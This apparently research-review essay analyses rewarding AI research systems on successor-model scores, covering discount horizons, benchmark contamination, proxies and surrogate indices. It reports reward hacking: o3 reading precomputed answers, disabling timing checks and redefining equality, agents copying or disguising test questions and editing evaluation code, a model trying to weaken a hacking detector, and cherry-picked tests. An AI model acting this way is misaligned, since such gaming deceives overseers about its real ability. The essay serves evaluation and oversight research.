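The researchers picked 1,024 situations in which a planner that looks all the way ahead and one that looks a single call ahead choose different actions. Small networks trained on outcomes agreed with the full planner in 88.7% of them, while networks trained on the one-step reward agreed with it in 11.4%. Adding a potential-based reward to the outcome reward barely changed the agreement (87.9%), which is consistent with the theorem by Ng and colleagues.

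Another experiment used the same process reward throughout and varied only γ. The last column counts the situations where the best action under that reward is not the best action for the final result.

| γ | Agrees with the full planner | Agrees with the one-step planner | Situations where the reward favors a worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 1,024 |
| 0.50 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 836 |
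| 0.70 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 482 |
| 0.85 | 76.7% | 17.5% | 164 |
| 0.95 | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0 |

The networks switched from mostly short-range to mostly long-range choices between γ = 0.50 and γ = 0.70. That range depends on this task's costs and clues, so it can't be used to choose a safe or useful γ for other tasks. The learned behavior closely followed the calculated incentive, which is the more interesting result.

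Networks trained on the two rewards were also about equally good at estimating what the clues implied, but they used those estimates differently. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of remaining calls from two to four, without changing the evidence or the permitted actions, the outcome-trained networks shifted 19% of their probability to other actions, close to the ideal planner's 20%. The networks trained on the one-step reward shifted 2%.

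The evidence from language models is more limited. The researchers trained Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, only on the outcome reward and the one-step reward, with no values of γ in between. The outcome reward produced a policy closest to the full planner, and the one-step reward produced a policy closest to the one-step planner, including when the researchers reworded the task. On a scale where 0 means identical behavior and 1 means no overlap, the outcome-trained model was 0.13 from the full planner and 0.19 from the one-step planner. The difference between these distances was smaller than in the small networks.

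Training tasks allowed at most four tool calls, and nothing after the answer affected the reward. The study therefore shows that how far ahead the reward extends affects how the model plans within a task, but it did not test whether the model would take into account anything after the task.

### Profit at the end of the quarter

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies much longer delays. Its agent buys produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Each day is a new conversation, and the agent carries its reasoning forward in a notebook. If it fails to deliver what a restaurant ordered, the restaurant may reduce its orders weeks later. At the end, the simulator computes a single profit figure, after deducting the estimated loss from orders that unhappy customers will withhold over the following 28 days.

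This business simulation resembles a research system working through many sessions toward one late score. Current models struggle with its delayed consequences. In 323 simulated quarters, missed deliveries shrank later orders, and leading models noted the connection in writing in 69 of them. In only 12 of those 69 did they go on to protect every customer within three days. Of 16 models tested, three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

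Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They restored a saved business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, had the model play out the rest of the quarter four times, and gave a reward of 1 to each run that finished with more profit than the saved run. Every action in a run received the same credit. The runs started from identical histories and faced the same random events, so differences between them came from the model's choices, a controlled comparison that isn't possible with successive frontier models.

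On a business it had not trained on, the model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. This improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133. If training had done nothing, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five. On another business, used during development, the trained model did better only because one run of the untrained model failed and received a fixed penalty. Among completed quarters, the trained model earned $859 less than the untrained model.

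The changes in behavior were clearer. The trained model withdrew protection from customers about once per quarter, down from 5.8 times, and one quarter in 12 lost more than $10,000, down from three. Judging by its written reasoning, its recognition of the effects of empty shelves barely changed. Training seems to have made the model act on delayed effects more consistently, but not notice them better. However, training consisted of only four updates based on 64 runs, and the model learned nothing from half of the 16 groups of four runs, because either every run in the group beat the saved profit or none did.

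One of the researchers' failed attempts also bears on successor scores. In an early version, they rewarded the model only for how well it restocked onions each morning. The daily reward rose, but profit over 90 days fell because products share delivery trucks, storage space and cash.

Another version used the profit in dollars as the reward. A run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000, which lowered its group's average, so the runs that didn't crash received strong positive credit, even some that earned $3,000 less than the saved run. The model's outputs grew longer, and by the sixth update only half of the runs finished, though the last two updates also started from earlier days. If a company compares only a few successors and one training run fails badly, every contribution to the others could look excellent for the same reason.

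### The missing test of goals

Studies of longer horizons in language models mostly measure skill at long tasks. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward partial progress through a long problem and report success rates on very hard mathematics. *h1* (2025) analyzes long tasks as chains of steps that a model must get right one after another. A model may improve in such studies without caring more about outcomes further in the future.

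In one isolated case, researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit its rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects such exploitation. The model tried to weaken the classifier, although nobody would use the classifier within that episode.

No published experiment seems to test directly whether rewarding a model for later results gives it longer-term goals. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks and vary only how far ahead the rewards extend, for instance to the end of one session, ten sessions or a hundred. They would then offer every copy the same choice between a small benefit now and a larger one that arrives after the longest of those periods. If copies with longer training horizons chose the later benefit more often, the training horizon would have changed their goals. The researchers would have to tell every copy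 what each option leads to, since a copy with a longer horizon might otherwise choose differently only because it had become better at predicting the future.

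## What could a system gain by influencing the model it will be scored on?

When a company scores a research system on a successor model, the system helps build what the company measures. An agent scored on its code can write better code or tamper with the tests. Because the successor learns from its training data, a research system can also choose data that makes the successor better at the company's tests without making it more useful. It needs no long-range goal to do this, and it doesn't have to break into anything because choosing training data is part of its job.

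### Real ability and test-specific gain

The successor's score has two parts:

S = A + T

A is ability, the score the successor would get on new tasks of the kind the company wants it to do. T is test-specific gain, the extra points it gets only on this test, for example because its training text included some of the questions. The company wants A but observes S.

Suppose a research system has a week to spend. A better data filter would add 0.3 points to A. Collecting text that resembles the test questions would add only 0.05 points to A, but 0.6 to T. Which choice earns more reward depends on how the company computes it.

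| Reward | Better filter | Test-like text |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the known test | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Score on a test where half the tasks are new | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Score on new tasks only | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Score on the known test, with no reward if an audit finds test-like text, which it does 60% of the time | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Test-like text is no longer worthwhile once new tasks make up more than about 58% of the test, or once the audit detects more than about 54% of cases. The choice also depends on how hard honest progress is. If the first week of filter work adds 1 point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25, a system rewarded on the known test would spend one week on the filter and then switch to test-like text.

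Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built tasks in which they could measure this kind of gain. Agents write programs that make predictions from tables of numbers, and they can check their score on a public test as often as they like. In one task the rows come in groups, such as several records from the same device, and the number to predict is:

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

The term βᵀx is a learnable pattern in the row's 50 features. The term b_e is a random offset shared by every row in group e. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a group's offset instead of predicting it. A hidden test uses new groups, so the lookup doesn't help there.

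The researchers gave seven agents 180 runs each. Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent got a high score without doing what the developers intended. On the two tasks that required predicting a quantity, the median gap between hidden-test error and public-test error was 1.005 in the runs classified as reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their labels.

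Agents cheated less where honest work was easier. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, although it did not fall in the task with groups, where the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score. The instruction to optimize the public score might excuse some of the cheating, but adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points, and most agents that cheated had recognized the problem in writing.

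### Training data that resembles the test

Rewarding a research system based on its successor's score encourages it to use training data that resembles the test whenever it can see the test or guess its contents. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents improve small language models on a chosen benchmark, under the same ten-hour limit as in *AutoTrainess*. The rules forbade training on the test questions. An AI judge checked each run, and any run it caught breaking the rules received the untrained model's score.

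An audit of the newer agents raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning test material in the training data, across five agents. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, noting in its code that it wanted to overfit. Others copied test questions into scripts that supposedly generated synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6 once changed only the function names in copied programming problems. Another time, it looked up which test questions its model had failed and generated training data for those.

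Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags at all, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

Agents can also raise T within the rules. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one small model to 89% on a benchmark of function calling (using software tools with the right inputs), while Google's version of that model scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google trained its version for many skills, and that ten hours of training for a single benchmark produce a narrower model. Contamination can also be accidental. The same agent often trained on this benchmark's test questions because the site that hosts them labels them as training data.

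Frontier models pick up test questions too, even if nobody intends it. SWE-bench Verified takes its coding problems from public software projects, which many companies also train on. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems.

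Faulty tests make this kind of memory more valuable. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accept only a function name that the problem description never mentions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Scoring much higher would mostly require having seen the fixes, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, marks the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*.

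OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes, so a model can gain points without solving the problem or remembering the answer.

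If a company had used such scores as a reward, a research system that wrote a data filter that let the fixes through would have earned credit for a better model. OpenAI's audits don't show that any research system did this on purpose.

### Changes that help the next model and harm later ones

A reward that ends with the next successor also ignores any harm to the models after it. Suppose a research system adds a shortcut to the training code that raises the next model's score by 0.3 points. The shortcut also makes the code harder to improve, so every later model scores 0.2 points lower than it otherwise would. With one successor's score as the reward, the shortcut earns 0.3. If the company chains rewards across generations, with γ at 0.9 and each generation rewarded for its performance, the shortcut is worth:

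0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.27 − 0.2 × 8.1 = −1.35

The chained reward therefore discourages the shortcut only if the critic can foresee harm that no model has yet shown. Chaining doesn't discourage test-like text, because such text would keep raising each later model's score as long as the company used the same test.

The argument for this route rests on the reward formula, and it applies equally to systems that don't know they are causing harm.

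### Contributions that are easy to credit

When a company rewards each contribution separately, it gives the most reward to work whose effect it can isolate. Suppose a data filter adds 0.3 points, which the company can confirm with an ablation. A rewrite of the company's testing tools adds 1 point because it helps every other research system choose better ideas, but the credit method attributes only 0.1 points to it. A research system would then get more reward for writing filters, whereas a shared score would favor the rewrite.

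The same bias could affect which kinds of research get done. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares general AI research, where developers can measure a model's error rate or a program's speed, with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend and has less reliable measures of success. It warns that reward hacking could hinder the automation of safety work while the rest of AI research goes ahead. Rewards based on successor models' scores could widen this gap. If the score mainly covers capabilities, a contribution that makes the successor safer receives little reward even when it works.

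This prediction also comes from the incentive. Researchers could test it by letting the same research system choose its projects under an individual reward and under a shared one.

### Influence over the evaluations

The choice of tests can affect the score as much as the model does. Suppose a successor gains 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 points on five tests. The average gain is 0.3, but the average of the best three is 0.53. A research system that could choose the tests could count only those three, raising its reward by more than three quarters without changing the successor. Any reward computed from measured results is vulnerable to this, including a reward from small early tests.

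Research systems could easily gain this influence. Researchers at OpenAI already write the evaluations for their own improvements, so a system that took over the whole job would do the same. Companies also change their benchmarks, as OpenAI did twice for coding, and a research system might help argue for a change.

Researchers have observed a cruder version, in which agents alter the scoring itself. METR tested OpenAI's 2025 model o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a GPU. Instead, o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and disabled the part of the system that allowed accurate timing. In another case, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison with the correct answer counted as a match.

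Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on these research tasks as on METR's general software tasks, where it occurred in 0.7% of runs. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the entire scoring function on the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. A research system that helps build a company's evaluations would also be able to read their scoring code.

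On one task, METR found that o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after being told not to. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which reprints METR's figures, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer likely intended. Each prompt was run 20 times, so the difference is three runs, too few to suggest that the instruction made cheating more likely. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the GPU program matched the user's intention, it said no all ten times.

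PostTrainBench had a similar problem in its early versions, when a Codex agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues then changed the prompts and added the AI judge.

### Traits passed on through training data

A research system that writes training data may also pass some of its own traits to the successor. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps:

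1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a student model on these responses.
4. They ask the student about topics related to the trait, such as its favorite animal.

The student can come to prefer cats even when it is trained only on numbers. Researchers find the effect most consistently when the teacher and student start from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation. If both models start with the same parameters, under certain conditions training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its parameters toward the teacher's. Successive models that share a pretraining run would also share starting parameters.

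Later experiments give conflicting results on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trait transferred only when that set was neither too small nor too large, and it did not transfer when the researchers trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the input began with the same standard instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

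Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, training text or architecture. They compared each student with controls that learned from a teacher without the trait. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting parameters and in the order of training text, these figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points.

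A data filter could have a similar effect without writing any text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions a method in which a teacher with a trait scores existing examples, and researchers keep those the teacher agrees with. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that text filtered this way can carry preferences even between different model families. A research system that chooses pages by its own judgment might therefore pass on some of its preferences, and checking those pages for forbidden words would not reveal this.

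It is less clear that a research system could pass on a goal. Most experiments test simple preferences, such as a favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that these experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept, because the teacher always likes the concept in question. The paper also describes a way to identify such traits without the training data, from changes in the student's parameters, which a company could check.

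A successor's score rewards a trait only if the trait raises the score, which can happen when another AI model does the grading. MIRI describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in April 2026. A reward model, which scores outputs during training, gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, several of which kept bringing up creatures. The new models learned this by ordinary imitation, not subliminal learning, because the goblins were visible in the text. The case shows that a quirk in a reward can pass from one model to the next without any system planning it.

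A system that already wanted its successors to share its goals would have a reason to pass them on under any of these rewards, even if doing so lowered the score.

### How far the safeguards reach

Held-out tests, whose questions the research system never sees, remove most of the benefit of copying questions. They work less well against narrow training. If the hidden questions come from the same benchmark as the visible ones, a model trained only for function calling will still score very well. A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, as a validation set does. Prasad and colleagues cite an attack that climbed a public leaderboard by exploiting repeated queries. With about nine successors a year, final scores would reveal little about the test, but agents can query a small test hundreds of times in a day. Hidden questions also don't address harm to later models, or traits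 that the questions don't cover.

Independent evaluators could take away the research system's influence over the choice of tests. They would still have to detect cheating, which is difficult even for specialists. METR checked one set of runs with an AI monitor and a manual inspection of unusually high scores. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the monitor alone found two more, and the inspection alone found one. METR also warns that penalizing only the cheating a monitor catches could teach a system to cheat less visibly, and suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring instead.

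Independence has to include technical separation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents in an OpenAI evaluation that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. A company might also worry that AI evaluators would favor agents from their own model family. Prasad and colleagues tested their two judges for this bias and found no significant effect.

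The weak signal from any one successor also offers some protection, because a research system could hardly learn to exploit a test for tiny gains by training on a few noisy scores. But the noise hides small honest improvements much better than it hides a large leak. In the earlier toy case, a leak worth 5 points would show up in a single pair of models, one with the leak and one without. An auditor would also notice a sudden 5-point gain more easily.

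A research system may not need to learn cheating from its successors' scores. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, and infers that it had learned to cheat in earlier training and continued to do so. The agents in PostTrainBench and BAITBENCH were prompted to raise a score and were not trained on the scores they earned. Their behavior is evidence that current agents sometimes game a score when asked to raise it, but neither benchmark tested whether training on a successor's score would make them do it more often.

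## Can early measurements stand in for the successor's score?

A company that doesn't want to wait 90 days for a successor's score can reward its research systems using a proxy it can measure sooner. For a data filter, the proxy could be the gain in a small training run, the gain on a benchmark after further training of the current model, or a person's or language model's forecast of the result. A proxy is available within minutes or days and gives each contribution its own score. But it only helps if it tracks the contribution's real value, and it may stop doing so once research systems start training on it.

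### When an early measurement is good enough

Medical researchers face the same problem. A drug trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers look at something that changes sooner, such as tumor size, which they call a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate and the facts recorded before treatment, knowing whether the patient got the drug must give them no further information about the outcome.

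A single measurement rarely meets this standard. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues therefore combine many short-term measurements into one prediction, the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

estimated effect on Y = E[index | treated] − E[index | untreated]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what researchers knew beforehand. From past cases where they eventually saw Y, researchers learn an index that predicts Y from S and X. They then apply it to a new experiment where they have S but not yet Y.

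Suppose that in a company's records, a contribution's gain in the successor is usually 0.3 times its gain in a small run plus 0.5 times its gain in a medium-sized run. A new filter gains 1.0 point in the small run and 0.4 in the medium one. This formula predicts a gain of 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 points in the successor, months before anyone trains it.

If the company compares runs that differ only in the filter, the prediction is correct on average under two assumptions. One is surrogacy, Prentice's criterion, which here means that the filter's whole effect on the successor's score must already show up in the two trial runs. If the filter also drops most of the text in one language, and only the successor's evaluation covers that language, the successor might lose 0.4 points that neither run could reveal. The real gain would then be 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.5.

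The second assumption, comparability, is that the same early results predict the same late outcome in the past data and in the new experiment. A company can break this assumption by changing its model design or by training research systems on the index. If past contributions came from people who were not trying to raise the medium-sized run's score for its own sake, the weight of 0.5 may be far too high for a system that is trying to do so.

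Using more early measurements makes it more plausible that together they can stand in for the successor's score, but it also requires more past data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), on long-term effects in experiments, notes that a regression of late outcomes on early ones needs at least as many past experiments as early measurements, and typically many more. A company with nine successors a year would have to build its records from controlled runs of individual contributions, since a successor's score doesn't separate their effects.

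Past data can also mislead. Perhaps the most careful teams got good results in small runs and also did better work on the successors. Small-run gains would then correlate with good successors without causing them, and the index would overestimate the value of every new gain to the successor. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises users' short-term engagement but lowers the number who stay.

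### What a better proxy is worth

Suppose a company has 100 ideas and can afford to use one. It picks the idea with the highest proxy score. If both the proxy and the true value follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the chosen idea is:

E[value of the chosen idea] = ρ × E[highest of N proxy scores]

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the proxy and the true value, both measured in standard deviations from their average. The highest of 100 proxy scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The true value of the idea with that score is on average about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean if ρ is 0.3, and about 2.0 if ρ is 0.8.

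| Correlation | Best of 10 ideas | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Even a poor proxy beats choosing at random, which is worth 0 on average. But screening more ideas is a poor way to make up for a weak proxy. With a correlation of 0.3, the company would have to screen roughly 50 billion ideas to do as well as it would with 100 ideas and a correlation of 0.8.

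The correlation also falls as the company gets more selective. If it keeps only the tenth of ideas with the best proxy scores, the ideas it keeps differ little in their scores, and a correlation of 0.8 across all ideas drops to about 0.48 among them.

Training makes this worse because it changes which ideas the system proposes. The proxy can be written as the true value plus an error. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have one of 0.75, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. A system rewarded on the proxy gains as much from raising the error as from raising the true value, so it will learn to do both. If this increases the standard deviation of errors to 3.2, the correlation falls to 0.3, even though the company still measures the proxy in the same way. If raising the error takes time away from raising the true value, the correlation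 can become negative.

### Small training runs and scaling laws

The usual proxy for a data filter is the small test described earlier. Because a gain there may not carry over to a large model, developers also use scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls with computing power. A common form is:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

L is the model's error on new text, C is the computing power, and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. The constants a and b set how large the rest of the error is and how fast it shrinks. Developers train models at several small sizes, fit the constants, and read off the error at full size. In this invented example b is 0.25:

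| Computing power | Error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.09 |

A reward based on the smallest run would favor the filter. If b is known, the first two rows are enough to fit both curves, and the fit correctly predicts that the filter will hurt the full-size model, even though the filter never loses in a small run. However, the predicted error is about twice as uncertain as the error from a single run, because it is 1.8 times the second run's error minus 0.8 times the first's. The method also fails if the curve changes shape beyond the sizes the company has tried.

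How well small runs work depends on seemingly minor details, such as the learning rate (the step size α in the update rule). In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data recipes by training small models of 70 to 125 million parameters, then compared the ranking with one from larger models. They tuned each larger model's training settings to its recipe, as companies do. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, and for some kinds of text it was close to zero or negative.

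A minor choice could reverse the ranking. In one comparison, a well-known dataset looked better at one learning rate, while a version with stricter removal of repeated text looked better at a slightly higher one. A research system rewarded by this test could gain or lose credit for a filter because of a setting that the company will tune again for the full run.

Wang, Wu and colleagues raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three small models by using learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. The results of small training steps depend mostly on how closely the training text matches the test text, whereas larger steps add effects that depend on the model's settings. The evidence comes from more than 20,000 training runs, but the largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

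*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of training text across 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Results from small models predicted the best collection for two tests of knowledge and science questions with fairly little compute, but the best collection for a test of social reasoning was hard to predict at every size. A company that rewarded research systems based on small runs would therefore get a much better signal for some skills than for others.

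Short runs can also mislead by favoring whatever helps early in training. Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, which studied programs that tune a network's learning rate automatically. Tuning for the result of a full training run takes too much computation, so these programs tune for the result a short way ahead. Even when that was 100 steps ahead, they set learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

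Suppose that cutting the learning rate immediately removes 0.1 of error caused by random jitter, but slows further error reduction from 0.0005 per step to 0.00005. After 100 steps, the low rate has reduced error by 0.105 and the high rate by 0.05. After 1,000 steps, the low rate has reduced it by 0.15 and the high rate by 0.5. A research system rewarded after 100 steps would learn to propose the low rate. A tiny learning rate can be good for comparing data but bad for training the final model, and a short test that rewards the system for its choice of rate doesn't show which use the rate suits.

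### Gains on the current model

A company could also apply a contribution to its current model and count the benchmark gain there in place of the gain in the successor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from companies that run online experiments, calls this shortcut an autosurrogate. It uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric.

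Early measurements are weaker evidence about a successor because the baseline changes. A contribution may fix a flaw that the next model won't have, or repeat an improvement already in its recipe. Similarly, among the coding agents discussed earlier, an agent's own score was a poor predictor of its best descendant's score.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, predicted how a variant of the Muon optimizer would affect a small language model by averaging the results of similar changes to other models. Most of those changes had helped, so the researchers predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The variant made the model worse by 0.036, because the model's standard recipe already used Muon. Claude Opus 5, which saw the recipe but none of the past results, predicted that the variant would make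 the model worse by 0.035.

### Forecasting the result

The proxy that takes the fewest resources is a prediction, by a person or a model, of which idea will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Without extra training, leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with a tool for finding related papers. The researchers' own fine-tuned system was right about 77% of the time and beat human experts. They had expected language models to beat experts because models can learn from far more papers and results.

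*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models fine-tuned on past leaderboard results could match or beat leading models at comparing research ideas to forecast which will succeed. It proposes using these smaller models as reward models for AI agents. Its experiments cover only language tasks and do not establish whether the forecasts help in choosing ideas to pursue.

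*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested forecasts inside a working research agent. For each of 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier searches, a model had to pick the one whose branch later produced the better solution. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% to 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and combining the three raised this to 69%. The models were forecasting a delayed result, because the label depends on what each candidate led to. However, the label favors candidates that scored well early, since those got more follow-up work.

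Small experiments helped much more than extra opinions. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when the model could first run its own pilot tests for five minutes, and to 84% when it had four hours. Pilots that used all the data were more reliable than those that used a sample. Removing the learning-rate schedule or the data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) from the pilots made the forecasts much worse, because the full solutions often depended on them.

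The researchers then used the forecasts to choose which of 15 candidates to run in full, on 20 research tasks with 24 hours of GPU time each. The average score rose from 0.684 without forecasts to 0.711 with them, and to 0.729 with five-minute pilots. Running every candidate and picking the best on validation data would have reached 0.748, so the pilots achieved about 70% of the available gain. Both methods reached the agent's usual 24-hour score in about 15 hours. A run with forecasts beat a run without them about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50%.

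Past results improve forecasts too. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments from nine research setups, which used about 172,000 GPU-hours. They gave Claude Opus 5 some of a setup's results and asked it to predict the gains from changes it hadn't seen. Across five setups, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains rose from 0.51 without past results to 0.77 with them. If those correlations held in the earlier selection example, the top-ranked of 100 ideas would have an expected gain of 1.9 standard deviations instead of 1.3.

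Results from other setups also helped, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on average across five small language models. Using results from other setups is closer to a company's situation, because a new successor has no results of its own yet. In one setup, the worst of 13 models with access to past results (0.64) ranked the changes better than the best model without them (0.62). But the language models in these pretraining experiments had 100 to 190 million parameters, and every experiment in a setup started from the same baseline, while a company's baseline changes with each model.

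Foster and colleagues ran the programs that the forecasts picked, while Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the forecasts against gains they had already measured. Neither group trained the agent that proposed the ideas, so it had no chance to learn which ideas the forecaster scored highly.

### Training a system on the proxy

*DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a proxy reward to train a language model to write data recipes, which are programs that select and process text for fine-tuning another model. Ideally the reward would be the fine-tuned model's benchmark score, but training and testing a model for each recipe was too slow. Instead, a second language model graded a sample of each recipe's output, giving 1 to a good example, 0.4 to a valid but irrelevant one, and 0 to a wrong or badly formatted one. Recipes that didn't run received a penalty.

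The researchers checked the grader by comparing its scores with real results on 8 to 12 datasets for each of six tasks. The correlation averaged 0.59 but ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, and with so few datasets, only two of the six correlations were clearly distinguishable from chance. Other common measures of data quality did worse, and some had negative correlations on mathematics or code.

The most informative test replaced the grade with a constant reward of 1 for any recipe that ran. The average score fell from 63.2 to 62.7 on new tasks from familiar fields, and from 46.8 to 44.1 in unfamiliar fields. Chen and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the model relies on the grades. But the model kept most of its performance without them, so that performance seems to have come from learning to write programs that run and from an earlier round of fine-tuning on good examples. The scores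 also come from the grader itself, so they measure how far training on the grades raised the grades, not whether the resulting models improved.

When the researchers tested the resulting models, the grades only loosely predicted benchmark scores. On physics questions, recipes by DataChef's largest version had an average grade of 61.4, against 19.7 for recipes by another model, Kimi K2. Small models fine-tuned on data from one working recipe from each scored 8.7 and 9.0 on the benchmark. Part of the gap in grades comes from Kimi K2's failed recipes, which counted as 0 in its average.

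The model may also have gamed its reward. Without the initial fine-tuning, it learned to write simple programs with few processing steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that it was avoiding the penalty for programs that crash instead of improving the data.

The Kaggle agents described earlier allow a direct comparison between proxy and real rewards. Yang and colleagues also trained the smaller agent using only a language model's predictions of the scores. It performed worse, with an average leaderboard percentile of 12.9 against 15.2 when trained on measured scores, but training took only about 30% of the GPU-hours.

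Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of training. They split the prediction's errors into random noise and bias, which stays the same however often the model repeats its prediction. Under their assumptions, their bound on the gap to the best possible score includes a term that grows with the square of the largest bias, and further training does not remove it. Bias does harm only when it favors some kinds of solution over others, because training compares solutions with each other.

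To correct the predicted scores, they measure the actual scores of about 10% of the groups of solutions. They give the measured scores more weight when the predictions are less accurate. With both corrections, the smaller agent reached the 16.4th percentile, slightly higher than with measured scores alone. When measured and predicted scores were mixed without corrections, it reached only the 13.5th.

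The correction can stretch or shrink the predicted scores but never reverse their order, which leaves room for gaming. If the predictor scores a trick above honest work, the corrected scores can at best tie the two, and the system can learn that the trick is worse only from real measurements. A company could supply these from medium-sized runs, but could hardly do so from successors.

### How a proxy changes the incentive

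Replacing the successor's score with a proxy shortens the time over which consequences affect training. If the small run finishes two days after the session, the incentivized episode lasts two days instead of 90. Training then doesn't directly reward caring about the successor, and a system that pursues only reward has much less time to interfere with how the company computes it. A forecast of the successor's score also shortens the wait but, as Carlsmith warned, can still favor long-range behavior.

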